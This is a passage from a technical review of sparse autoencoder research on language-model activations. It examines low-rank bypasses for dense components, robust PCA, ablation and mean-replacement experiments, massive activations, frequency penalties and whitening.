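The instability has a simple geometric cause, which Delisle and Tan prove for a signal along a single direction. Suppose the activation is $av_1$ with $a > 0$, and let $u$ be any unit vector perpendicular to $v_1$. Two latents can share the signal if their directions are

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v_1 - \sin\theta\, u$$

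When both have the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their parts perpendicular to $v_1$ cancel and their sum is exactly $av_1$. Each choice of $u$ and of $\theta$ between 0° and 90° gives another exact solution.

For example, if $a = 10$ and $\theta = 60°$, the two directions are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) in coordinates along $v_1$ and $u$. Each latent has the value 10, and they sum to (10, 0). Zeroing one of them leaves (5, −8.7), which halves the signal and adds a large component along $u$ that was absent from the original activation. Such a latent can therefore look vital to the model even though the damage from zeroing it comes mostly from breaking a cancellation inside the SAE. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such latents per model, and at most 2.6% of them recurred across seeds. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, latents partly aligned with $v_1$ filled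 about 63 of the 64 slots.

TopK treats these codes as equivalent as long as they fit into the $k$ slots, because it limits the number of active latents but not their size. An L1 penalty distinguishes them by their total activation. In the example, the two latents have a total value of 20, while one latent aligned with $v_1$ would need only 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. The signal was still spread over many latents. The number partly aligned with $v_1$ grew from about 65 to about 1,300, but most of them now recurred.

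This is evidence against the stronger part of Deng and colleagues' hypothesis, that the dense component is inherently unsuited to sparse representation. One latent, or two latents pointing in opposite directions, can represent a one-dimensional signal exactly, and a small change to the training objective makes the important latents reproducible. However, dense latents still take up active slots under any penalty on magnitude, which is the better argument for a bypass.

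### Why the absorbed part resembles the principal components

Deng and colleagues identify the absorbed component as the top principal components and outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with unusually large values. They describe its subspace as nearly identical in geometry to that of the top 24 principal components. Much of this result follows from the bypass itself, so it is only partly a discovery about the model.

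Switch the sparse part off and subtract the mean from the data. The bypass then has to reconstruct $x$ alone, through $r$ dimensions. If it projects onto a subspace with orthonormal basis $U$, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, its error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - UU^\top x\rVert_2^2 = \mathrm{tr}(C) - \mathrm{tr}(U^\top C U)$$

The first term is the total variance, which is fixed. The second is the variance inside the chosen subspace, which is largest when $U$ spans the top $r$ eigenvectors of $C$, the top $r$ principal components. The Eckart–Young theorem (1936) shows that no other linear bypass of rank $r$ can do better. The result holds for any data, including data with no computationally special directions.

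*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin et al., 2019) adds that training without regularisation finds this subspace but not the individual principal directions. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$, replacing $A$ with $GA$ and $B$ with $BG^{-1}$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged. The 24 numbers inside the bypass therefore have no individual meaning, and labelling them like latents would be a mistake.

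With the sparse part switched on, the best bypass can differ from PCA. If the SAE's output is held fixed, the bypass has to fit only what the SAE misses. Say one direction has a variance of 50, of which the SAE leaves 2 unexplained, and another has a variance of 10, of which the SAE leaves 6. The first direction would rank higher in PCA, but a rank-one bypass would reduce the error more by capturing the second. Departures from PCA would therefore give some evidence about which parts of the activation resist sparse coding. Close agreement with PCA is weak evidence that the bypass has isolated something special, because a bypass trained without the sparse part would also match PCA. Outlier dimensions add little evidence, because coordinates with very large variance weigh heavily in the top principal components anyway. The causal evidence is stronger. Deng and colleagues report that removing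 the absorbed component harms predictions much more than removing the top 24 principal components.

An SAE without a bypass can also come to resemble PCA. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that when the number of active latents, $k$, approaches the dimension of the activation, learning the directions of greatest variance becomes a competitive solution. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768-dimensional activations, many dense latents appeared from about $k = 256$ and especially at $k = 512$, where the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret. Some dense latents may therefore result from a large $k$, and the number that a bypass can remove depends on the SAE it is added to.

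### When a low-rank plus sparse split is unique

Even if an activation is the sum of a dense part and a sparse part, an algorithm given only the sum may not be able to recover them. Statisticians call a simpler version of this problem robust PCA. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (Candès, Li and colleagues, 2009) considers a matrix $M = L + S$, where $L$ has low rank and most entries of $S$ are zero. One example is surveillance video with one frame per column. The static background is nearly the same in every frame, so it has low rank, while people walking past change only a few pixels.

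Some matrices have no unique split. A matrix with a single 1 in the corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one and is also sparse, so it could belong entirely to $L$ or entirely to $S$. The opposite trouble arises when the nonzero entries of $S$ all fall in one column, because $S$ then has low rank too. Candès and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring that the singular vectors of $L$ spread over many entries, a condition known as incoherence, and that the nonzero entries of $S$ lie in random positions. They then solve

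$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \lVert L\rVert_* + \lambda \lVert S\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to } L + S = M$$

where $\lVert L\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $L$ and serves as a stand-in for its rank. For an $n \times n$ matrix and $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, they prove that this recovers both parts exactly with high probability. The rank of $L$ can grow almost in proportion to $n$, and $S$ can be nonzero in a constant fraction of its entries.

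Most coordinates of an activation are nonzero, and only its coefficients in a suitable dictionary are sparse. Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *A Dictionary Based Generalization of Robust PCA*, cover this case with the model $Y = X + RA$, where $X$ has low rank, $R$ is a dictionary and $A$ holds the sparse coefficients. (This $A$ is unrelated to the bypass matrix.) In this model, the split can fail because $RA$ itself has low rank or because $X$ is sparse in the dictionary. In a language model, $RA$ could have low rank if many rare features shared a few directions, and $X$ could be sparse in the dictionary if a direction in the low-rank subspace were also a good dictionary item for something rare.

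Rambhatla and colleagues prove that recovery is possible when the two parts are different enough, but a trained bypass is far outside the conditions of their theorem. They assume that the dictionary is known, while an SAE learns its dictionary at the same time as the bypass. They also require that $A$ have at most

$$\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{r}$$

nonzero coefficients in total. Here $m$ is the number of columns, which would be tokens, and $\mu$ is a measure of overlap between the two parts, from 0 to 1 (not the mean activation). With $r = 24$ and no overlap at all, the limit is one active latent per 48 tokens. Working SAEs have 20 to 200 active latents on each token. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a unique split might still exist in that range, but it offers no guarantee for the split that Deng and colleagues obtained.

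The training objective also differs. Robust PCA penalizes everything in the low-rank part through the nuclear norm, whereas a bypass can represent anything within its $r$ dimensions without a penalty.

### How a bypass can absorb a sparse feature

Suppose a rank-one bypass projects onto a direction $u$ that carries an always-on signal, and a rare feature has a direction $d$ whose cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.8. The feature fires at strength 10 on 1% of tokens. When it fires, the bypass captures 8 units along $u$ and leaves 6 units in a perpendicular direction. The SAE can still learn a latent for the feature, but the latent would have the wrong direction and reduce the error less. Leaving the feature out now adds an average squared error of $6^2 \times 0.01 = 0.36$ per token, compared with $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$ without the bypass, so the SAE may instead learn another latent that reduces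 the error more.

If $d$ equals $u$, the remainder contains none of the feature, so no latent can represent it, however sparse and interpretable the feature is. The bypass adds the feature's value to the always-on signal and passes on only their sum. A search of the dictionary will not find the feature, even though reconstruction is perfect and there are fewer dense latents.

Most features should be safe from this, because a random direction in 2,304 dimensions has on average only about 1% of its squared length in a given 24-dimensional subspace. Features that line up with the subspace are at risk, and Rambhatla and colleagues include a quantity that would reveal them: the largest share of any dictionary item's squared length that lies in the low-rank subspace. A researcher could train an SAE without a bypass, compute this share for each of its latents and inspect those with high values.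 A latent that has a high share and rarely fires may be a sparse feature that the bypass would absorb.

A high-variance direction can also come from a sparse feature. A feature that fires at strength 30 on 0.5% of tokens has a mean square of 4.5, so a rank-one path trained alone would carry it instead of an always-on signal with a mean square of 4. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2025) analyses a related failure in random matrices that combine one planted signal with a sparse background. If the background has a nonzero mean and the signal is below a critical strength, the top eigenvector can follow the background, and the signal may be visible only in the second eigenvector.

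Massive activations show that a top principal component can be sparse. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance, but only 3% once they exclude the first position of each text. This component therefore matters mainly on one token per text, which makes it extremely sparse. The first component in Gemma 2 2B is probably dense, since a pair of dense latents reconstructs most of it. We can't tell whether the other dimensions that the rank-24 bypass absorbs are dense just because they are among the top principal components.

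Joint training partly prevents the low-rank bypass from absorbing sparse features. When the bypass has too few dimensions for everything, using them for an always-on signal frees more slots in the sparse part than using them for a rare feature. But if dimensions are left over, absorbing sparse features as well frees slightly more.

### Choosing the rank

Minimizing reconstruction loss cannot determine $r$, because adding a dimension never worsens the best attainable loss. The number of dense latents is also not enough on its own, because it can show that $r$ is too small but not that it is too large. It is sensible to check as well that each added dimension is active on most tokens, that latents for known rare concepts survive, and that the benefit remains when the SAE has one fewer latent for each added dimension. Another control is a bypass along random directions, which adds the same capacity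 without targeting anything. Delisle and Tan used this control on DINOv2, an image model, and the unexplained share of variance outside the first component was 0.344 with a random direction and 0.333 with the principal direction.

A subspace can also be chosen by a measure other than variance. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) rank directions by how strongly a small change along them affects the model's final layer. They average the matrix of these effects, the Jacobian, over 1,000 prompts and keep the directions with the largest singular values. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they tried keeping 768, 1,152, 1,536 and 1,792 of the 2,304 directions and used 1,536 in their main experiments.

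The filtering used by Noroozi and colleagues has nearly the opposite purpose to a bypass. It gives the SAE the influential directions and discards those with little influence, whereas Deng and colleagues take a small set of influential directions away from the SAE. Filtering slightly improved benchmark scores for Noroozi and colleagues' proposed SAE design when each probe used very few latents, but gave no apparent improvement with more latents. Ranking directions by influence could also help in choosing how many a bypass should carry, since it would show whether the next direction by variance has much effect on the model's output.

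A rank chosen at one layer may not suit another. In Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component holds 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer, where the rank-one bypass no longer made top latents more reproducible. In Gemma 2 2B, layers 10 to 22 share much of their dense subspace, so the layer 12 result is more likely to hold there than in the first or last few layers. The experiment supports trying a small bypass in other models, but it doesn't show that 24 dimensions, or 1% of the width, will be the right size for them.

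## What happens when the dense part is removed

To test whether Gemma 2 2B needs the 24-dimensional component that their bypass absorbs, Deng and colleagues removed it from the activations at layer 12. The model's cross-entropy rose to 7.5 times its normal value. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same subspace, raised it to only 2.8 times normal, and ablating the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the component raised it to 2.9 times.

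Deng and colleagues also measured how well a question's topic could be classified on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy was 98.7% with the component and fell to chance without it. Ablating 2,048 latents aligned with the topics left accuracy almost unchanged. They conclude that the component is causally necessary and that sparse dictionaries encode it redundantly. The model clearly depends on the component, but the rise in cross-entropy is too large to come from missing information alone.

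### Worse than guessing

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a cross-entropy of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$ nats. Ablation multiplies Gemma's loss by 7.5, so the ablated model does worse than uniform guessing if the normal loss is above $12.45 / 7.5 \approx 1.66$ nats.

The normal loss is almost certainly higher than that. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of test results for one SAE at this layer, lists a loss of 2.94 nats for the unedited model. From that baseline, removing the component would raise the loss to about 22 nats, compared with 8.2 for removing the top 24 principal components and 8.5 for removing the 787 latents. At 22 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in four billion, roughly 15,000 times lower than uniform guessing would.

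A well-calibrated model with no information about the context could still predict tokens from their overall frequency, and its loss would be below 12.45 nats. A loss this high therefore means the model is confidently predicting wrong tokens.

The Neuronpedia page also lists a loss of 12.44 nats "with ablation", which in the SAEBench scoring formula means setting the whole activation to zero. Deleting all 2,304 dimensions is less harmful than deleting 24 of them, although it destroys at least as much information. Much of the damage from deleting the 24 must come from how later layers process the remaining 2,280, whose combination did not occur in training. RMSNorm probably contributes, because it scales up the rest of the activation when a large component is removed, which can make predictions overconfident. The entropy-regulating latents in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* work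 through the same rescaling.

### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

Part of the component consists of outlier dimensions, which researchers first described in GPT-2 in 2021, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). Caples and Neuhaus recount how Anthropic researchers ruled out several causes and hypothesized that these dimensions come from Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

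*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "massive activations" for values larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. They usually occur on the first token or on punctuation, and these tokens are often attention sinks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how one leads to the other in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write extreme values into a few coordinates when a token's vector lines up with a trigger direction. The first token's vector almost always does, because that token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The values stay in the residual stream until a late block cancels them.

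In between, each layer normalises the vector before reading it. The extreme values make up nearly all of the vector's length, so after normalisation the attention heads receive almost the same input from each of these tokens. When no other token is useful to a head, it can attend to these by default. The massive activations supply a near-constant that later layers depend on, even though it carries almost no information about the text.

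A model can also learn to work without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and adding a second normalisation at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8, and attention sinks remained about as common. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another intervention, weakening the gradients that flow through part of the attention step, which also suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place.

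*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a protected channel for their answers did not prevent massive activations, which formed again inside that channel. Massive activations therefore seem to depend on how the network normalises and trains rather than on a lack of storage space. If Deng and colleagues' component contains them, "causally necessary" applies to the trained model they studied, not to language modelling in general.

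*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that outlier dimensions in the last layer help models predict frequent tokens, so not every outlier is a constant.

### Replacing values with zero or with their mean

Replacing a value with its average instead of zero can separate a constant from information, because the average preserves the constant and removes whatever varies with the text. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) made both replacements in many models, at the layer where massive activations first appear. They used separate averages for first tokens and later ones. The table converts their perplexities on Wikipedia text to nats and also lists the loss from uniform guessing.

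| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to mean | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.09 | 4.62 | 2.09 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.85 | 1.96 | 1.85 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.86 | 56.3 | 1.86 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.64 | 9.10 | 1.64 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.61 | 17.1 | 1.61 | 10.4 |

In Gemma 7B, zeroing the massive activations multiplied the loss by 30, but replacing them with fixed averages did not measurably increase it. Removing values that carry almost no information about the text can therefore push the loss far above the guessing baseline. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing them multiplied the loss by only 2.2, so massive activations alone probably don't explain all of the 7.5-fold increase that Deng and colleagues found, though the two experiments intervened at different layers. Even from a low starting loss of 2.09 nats, a 7.5-fold increase gives a loss of almost 16 nats.

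Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on the first principal component, setting it either to its overall mean or to its mean at the same token position. In Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose from 3.004 to 3.188 nats with the overall mean, but only to 3.007 with the position mean. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 2.600 to 4.610 with the overall mean and did not change with the position mean. In both models, the component behaves like a fixed value at each token position.

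Qwen-2.5-7B's loss, by contrast, rose from 2.578 to 8.443 with the overall mean and was still 4.437 with the position mean. The first component dominates Qwen's activations even after the first position. An average over texts would be wrong wherever large values fall on different tokens in different texts, even if the size of those values is nearly fixed.

Delisle and Tan also found that the first component in Gemma 2 2B mostly separates special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, from ordinary ones. Without special tokens, its share of the variance falls from 77% to 15%. Gemma Scope's SAEs exclude these tokens, so the pair of dense latents that reconstructs the first component in those SAEs may follow a different direction. Including or excluding special tokens could also change which 24 directions PCA finds.

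Another of their experiments shows that the damage occurs in the layers that run without the removed component. They removed the same direction from the output of the layer 1 MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 nats. Restoring the component's original value at layer 16 lowered the loss only to 10.82, because the layers in between had already run without it.

### Why nearly identical subspaces can differ

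These results make it less surprising that removing two similar subspaces could have very different effects. How they are removed may matter more than the subspaces themselves.

If $V$ holds the top 24 principal components and $\mu$ is the mean activation, there are two ways to remove them:

$$x - VV^\top(x-\mu) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x - VV^\top x$$

The first version removes only the variation, while the second also removes the part of the mean that lies in the subspace. That part can be large. In Pythia-1.4B, the mean activation has a cosine similarity of 0.949 with the first principal component. Subtracting the bypass output $BAx$ also removes a constant part, so comparing it with the first version of PCA removal would compare zeroing with mean replacement.

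The bypass also need not be a projection, so subtracting its output can give a different result from PCA removal even when both act on the same subspace. Suppose PCA finds the first of two coordinates, and the bypass writes only along that coordinate but outputs $x_1 + 2x_2$ instead of $x_1$. For the activation (10, 5), PCA removal leaves (0, 5). Subtracting the bypass output of 20 leaves (−10, 5), which reverses the first coordinate instead of removing it. Training can produce such a bypass because the SAE beside it can correct the bypass's errors.

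Small errors in angle also matter when some values are huge. If an activation has a length of 1,000 along one direction and the removed direction is 3 degrees off, the removal leaves a vector of length $1{,}000 \times \sin 3° \approx 52$. Neuronpedia gives 149 as the length of a typical activation at this layer, so the leftover would be about a third of that. It would be almost perpendicular to the original direction, where large values may be unusual. Either removal could therefore be the more harmful one, depending on which subspace fits the outlier less closely.

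Another explanation favours Deng and colleagues. The two subspaces could share 23 of their 24 directions and differ completely in the last, and their average overlap would still be 96%. Joint training with the SAE might have added to the bypass a direction that the model needs but that PCA ranks too low to include. Then the gap between 7.5 and 2.8 would be a real discovery about the model.

### Controls that could separate the explanations

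The simplest control is to remove both subspaces by orthogonal projection and keep the mean at each position. If the factor of 7.5 falls close to 1, the model mainly depended on a constant. If the loss stays high and the gap to PCA remains, the component probably carries information specific to the text.

The experimenter can also resample the component, replacing it with the one from another text at the same position, so its values remain realistic but no longer match the current text. The results still depend on the exact procedure. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by the damage from resampling them. When they drew new values at every token, only 4.0% of the top 50 recurred in an SAE trained from another seed. When they drew new values only where a latent already fired, 83.0% recurred.

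A norm-matched control compares the removal with random changes of the same size to the activation. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) used such controls in experiments that kept only the leading directions of variation across tokens. This truncation lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points at one layer, but it harmed the model's behaviour more than every random change of the same size in only 2 of 12 settings. Without the controls, the leading directions would have seemed more special than they were.

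Ablating the 787 latents is hard to compare with removing the component, because it removes only those latents' contributions, and other active latents can still write into the same subspace. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80, ablating 787 latents of average density would remove about four of the 80 active on a token. Latents aligned with the component probably fire more often than that, but ablating them may still be a much smaller intervention than deleting the subspace.

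The factor of 2.9 may also include damage from removing latents whose contributions had cancelled those of other latents. In four other models, Delisle and Tan split each top latent's contribution into a part along the first principal component and a part outside it. Removing only the outside part did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. A fairer comparison would report how much of the activation inside the subspace each ablation removes.

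### Whether topic information is lost

The fall in topic classification accuracy from 98.7% to chance is also ambiguous. A classifier trained on intact activations can fail on edited ones even if the topic is still recoverable, because its decision boundaries no longer fit the shifted data. Retraining the classifier after the removal would test whether the edited activations still contain the topic information.

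Delisle and Tan trained classifiers with and without the first principal component, the direction with the most variance. Across four text classification tasks, average accuracy in Gemma 2 2B was 86.04% in both cases, and no model lost more than 0.02 percentage points. Classifiers that used only the first component reached 38% to 40%, little better than the 35% expected from guessing, so this component was almost unrelated to these labels.

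A 24-dimensional subspace can hold far more information than a single dimension. But removing it would make a retrained linear classifier fall to chance only if the average activation became the same for every topic, so the subspace would have to contain all the differences between topic averages. For MMLU's four broad subject groups, those differences span at most three dimensions and could easily fit, but for all 57 subjects they could span 56, which would not. A fall to chance on all 57 subjects after retraining would therefore be strong evidence that the component holds the topic in a compact form.

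The result for the 2,048 topic-aligned latents is easier to interpret, because accuracy barely changed and damage to the model can't explain that. Enough topic information remained elsewhere for the classification to work, so switching off the latents that look most relevant to a topic is not a reliable way to remove that topic.

### The carrier scaffold in Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, also describe a scaffold that a model depends on, but theirs consists of SAE latents. They trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, on four layers of each model, and matched latents over time by how similarly they fired. Carriers are the latents that stayed stable through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. A model's carriers, 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M, form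 what they call the carrier scaffold.

To measure its importance, they ablated all the carriers at once across the layers, then did the same with two other groups of about the same size, roots and leaves. Roots are latents that fire broadly enough to contain much of the firing of at least ten others, and the ones used here were less persistent than the carriers. Leaves are latents that contain no others. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, relative to the model running on intact SAE reconstructions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

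| Latents ablated | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Ablating carriers did the most damage in both models, although in Pythia-160M the intervals for carriers and roots overlap widely. The difference is clear in Pythia-410M, where ablating leaves also did more damage than ablating the non-persistent roots. Persistence is therefore a better guide to importance here than a latent's place in the hierarchy. Scores for single latents showed no difference between roots, leaves and those in between, so the effect appears only when many latents are ablated together.

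In Pythia-160M, the carriers that are hardest to interpret mattered most. Ablating the 19 with unclear labels, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. The interval runs from 0.06 to 2.55, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Ablating the other 32, which respond to text such as discourse markers and word endings, raised the loss by 0.001 nats.

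The carriers also appear early. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 73% of them were present in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M. Pythia-160M's loss was still above 5 nats at that point, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. This is partly because of how carriers are defined, since a latent that first appeared after the step-40,000 checkpoint could not be stable in four of the six checkpoints. But the definition does not require so many to be present by step 1,000.

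Stecher and colleagues describe the ablation as zeroing in their methods section and as replacement with the batch mean in their results. The choice probably matters less here than for an outlier dimension, because most of these latents are already at zero on most tokens. But another experiment suggests that some of the damage comes from unfamiliar inputs. When they kept the carriers active but replaced their decoder directions with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the carriers altogether.

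Both studies suggest that a small part of a model's activations can matter far more than its size would indicate, and that testing one latent at a time can miss this. But Deng and colleagues argue that their component is unsuited to sparse representation, whereas the carriers are entries in a sparse dictionary. Most of the carriers are probably not dense latents either, since the median root in Pythia-410M fires on about 5% of tokens, below the usual threshold of 10%. The effects also differ in scale, since removing the carriers raises Pythia-160M's loss by less than a third.

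The two scaffolds could still overlap. In Pythia-160M, as in some other models, TopK SAEs spread the first principal component over dozens of latents with unstable directions. If those latents fire on the same tokens each time, Stecher and colleagues' matching could count them as persistent, because it compares firing patterns rather than directions. Measuring how much of each carrier's direction lies in the top principal components would show whether some carriers are pieces of a dense signal.

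## Frequency penalties, whitening and linear skip connections

The low-rank bypass gives the dense component a separate path. Other researchers have penalised dense latents during training, rescaled the activations beforehand, added a full linear map beside the sparse part, or changed how the encoder scores its latents. Of these methods, only the penalty was designed to remove dense latents.

### Penalising latents that fire often

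The usual penalty in a JumpReLU SAE counts active latents. Averaged over a batch of tokens, it equals $\lambda \sum_i \omega_i$, where $\omega_i$ is the density of latent $i$. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in a March 2025 post that this sum depends only on the mean density. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as 100 latents that each fire on 0.5%, so training keeps the frequent one whenever it lowers the reconstruction error more. They replaced the penalty with

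$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of latents and $\omega_0$ is the density at which the added term equals the ordinary one. They tried $\omega_0 = 0.1$ and $\omega_0 = 0.01$. With 0.1, a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens costs 5% more than before, while one that fires on 50% costs six times as much. They preferred this to simply squaring the densities, which would charge rare latents almost nothing and bunch all the densities around the mean.

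The experiment used SAEs with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated latents with densities above 10%, and with $\omega_0 = 0.1$ the other densities barely changed. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than in a standard JumpReLU SAE, but it still compared well with TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly).

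Smith and colleagues also scored interpretability by having a language model explain each latent and then predict its activations from the explanation. A plain average of these scores can mislead, because an SAE with thousands of latents for particular word pairs would score well even if a few hundred unreadable dense latents did all the reconstruction. They therefore weighted each latent's score by its density. The penalised SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs on this weighted score, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0.

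### Splitting one dense latent into many

A commenter on the post objected that dense latents might be basis directions for a real dense subspace. Breaking them into rarer latents would then move the SAE further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improved. One team member replied that this was quite plausible and that they had shared the penalty as an interesting idea, without being confident that it was better. Another argued that ad hoc training methods are fine if the evaluation measures the right thing, but the commenter doubted that automated interpretability scores do. The post lists the same worry, that the penalty may split dense latents into several equally unreadable ones, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug".

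This kind of splitting lowers the penalty. Suppose a latent with a density of 50% becomes ten latents that each fire on a different 5% of tokens. L0 and the reconstruction can stay the same, but with $\omega_0 = 0.1$ the penalty falls from $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ to $10 \times 0.05 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, in units of $\lambda$. Unlike a bypass, splitting frees no slots, because the ten latents together still fill one slot on half of all tokens. It also uses ten dictionary entries instead of one.

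A JumpReLU latent fires on everything above its threshold, so the ten latents could not each cover a separate band of the signal's range. They would have to use other directions, such as topic. One might fire on late positions in legal texts and another on late positions in code. Each would be easier to label than the original latent, but a reader of the dictionary might not realise that the model has a single signal for position.

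The penalty makes reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that something like this happens. If training had dropped the dense directions, all of their variance would have become reconstruction error. So unless they carried little variance, most of the dense content must still be in the code, either in rarer latents or mixed into the directions of sparse ones. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also supports the objection, because it found a dense subspace that is stable across training seeds. A direct test would sum the densities of all latents that point close to an old dense direction, with and without the penalty. If the total stays the same, the penalty has only divided the signal among latents.

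The penalty has since been used in a public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The main penalty pushes L0 towards a chosen target, and the frequency penalty acts on latents that fire often. An aggressive version of the frequency penalty eliminated every latent with a density above 10%. The absence of dense latents from such an SAE is a result of the penalty and is not evidence about whether Gemma 3 has dense directions.

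### Whitening the activations

In *All-but-the-Top* (2017), Mu, Bhat and Viswanath found that word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context, share a large mean and a few dominant directions, partly related to how common a word is. Subtracting the mean and removing roughly one principal component per 100 dimensions improved results on word-similarity tests. At Gemma 2 2B's width, the same rule would remove 23 directions, almost as many as Deng and colleagues' bypass carries. But unlike a language model's activations, finished word vectors don't feed into later layers that could depend on the deleted part.

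Whitening keeps every direction and changes its scale. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, estimate the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix of a model's activations. They factor the covariance as $EDE^\top$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances. The SAE then works on

$$z = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x - \mu), \qquad \text{with} \qquad x = \mu + ED^{1/2}z$$

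The entries of $z$ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The second formula converts the SAE's output back to ordinary activations before the loss is computed against $x$. The result is an SAE with a fixed, reversible transform before and after it.

Whitening is reversible, so a signal present on every token is still present on every token afterward, but its share of the variance can shrink greatly. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for 93.4% of the variance. Whitening would reduce that share to 1/768, or 0.13%.

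Rare features stand out more after whitening. Suppose a dense signal and a rare feature each have their own whitened direction, so both have a mean square of 1. The dense signal typically has a size of about 1, while a feature that fires on 0.5% of tokens must reach about $1/\sqrt{0.005} \approx 14$ when it fires. If TopK has too few slots to keep both on a token where the rare feature fires, it is likely to keep the rare feature and drop the dense signal.

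That choice can increase the error in the original units. Suppose two directions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a centred activation is (12, 3). Its whitened form is (1.2, 3), so a code that keeps only the larger entry reconstructs (0, 3), with a squared error of 144. Keeping the other entry would give an error of 9. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening also amplifies low-variance directions that may contain only noise.

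They trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with two dictionary sizes, three penalty strengths for ReLU and two values of L0 for TopK. This design gives 12 matched pairs for ReLU and 8 for TopK, each with one SAE trained with whitening and one without, so the 40 configurations they count are individual SAEs. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
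|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

All the changes are statistically significant except the last two for TopK, so the gain in sparse probing is the only benefit that both designs share. For ReLU, targeted probe perturbation rose by 372%, but from a very low start, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on both of the last two measures. The TopK comparison holds L0 (the number of active latents) fixed, but the ReLU comparison holds only the penalty weight fixed. Whitening changes the units in which the penalty measures latents, so the same weight can produce a different L0, which might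 account for some of the ReLU gains.

The share of the loss that TopK SAEs fail to recover roughly triples, from 1.0% to 3.2%. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this increase would add about 0.2 nats to the loss.

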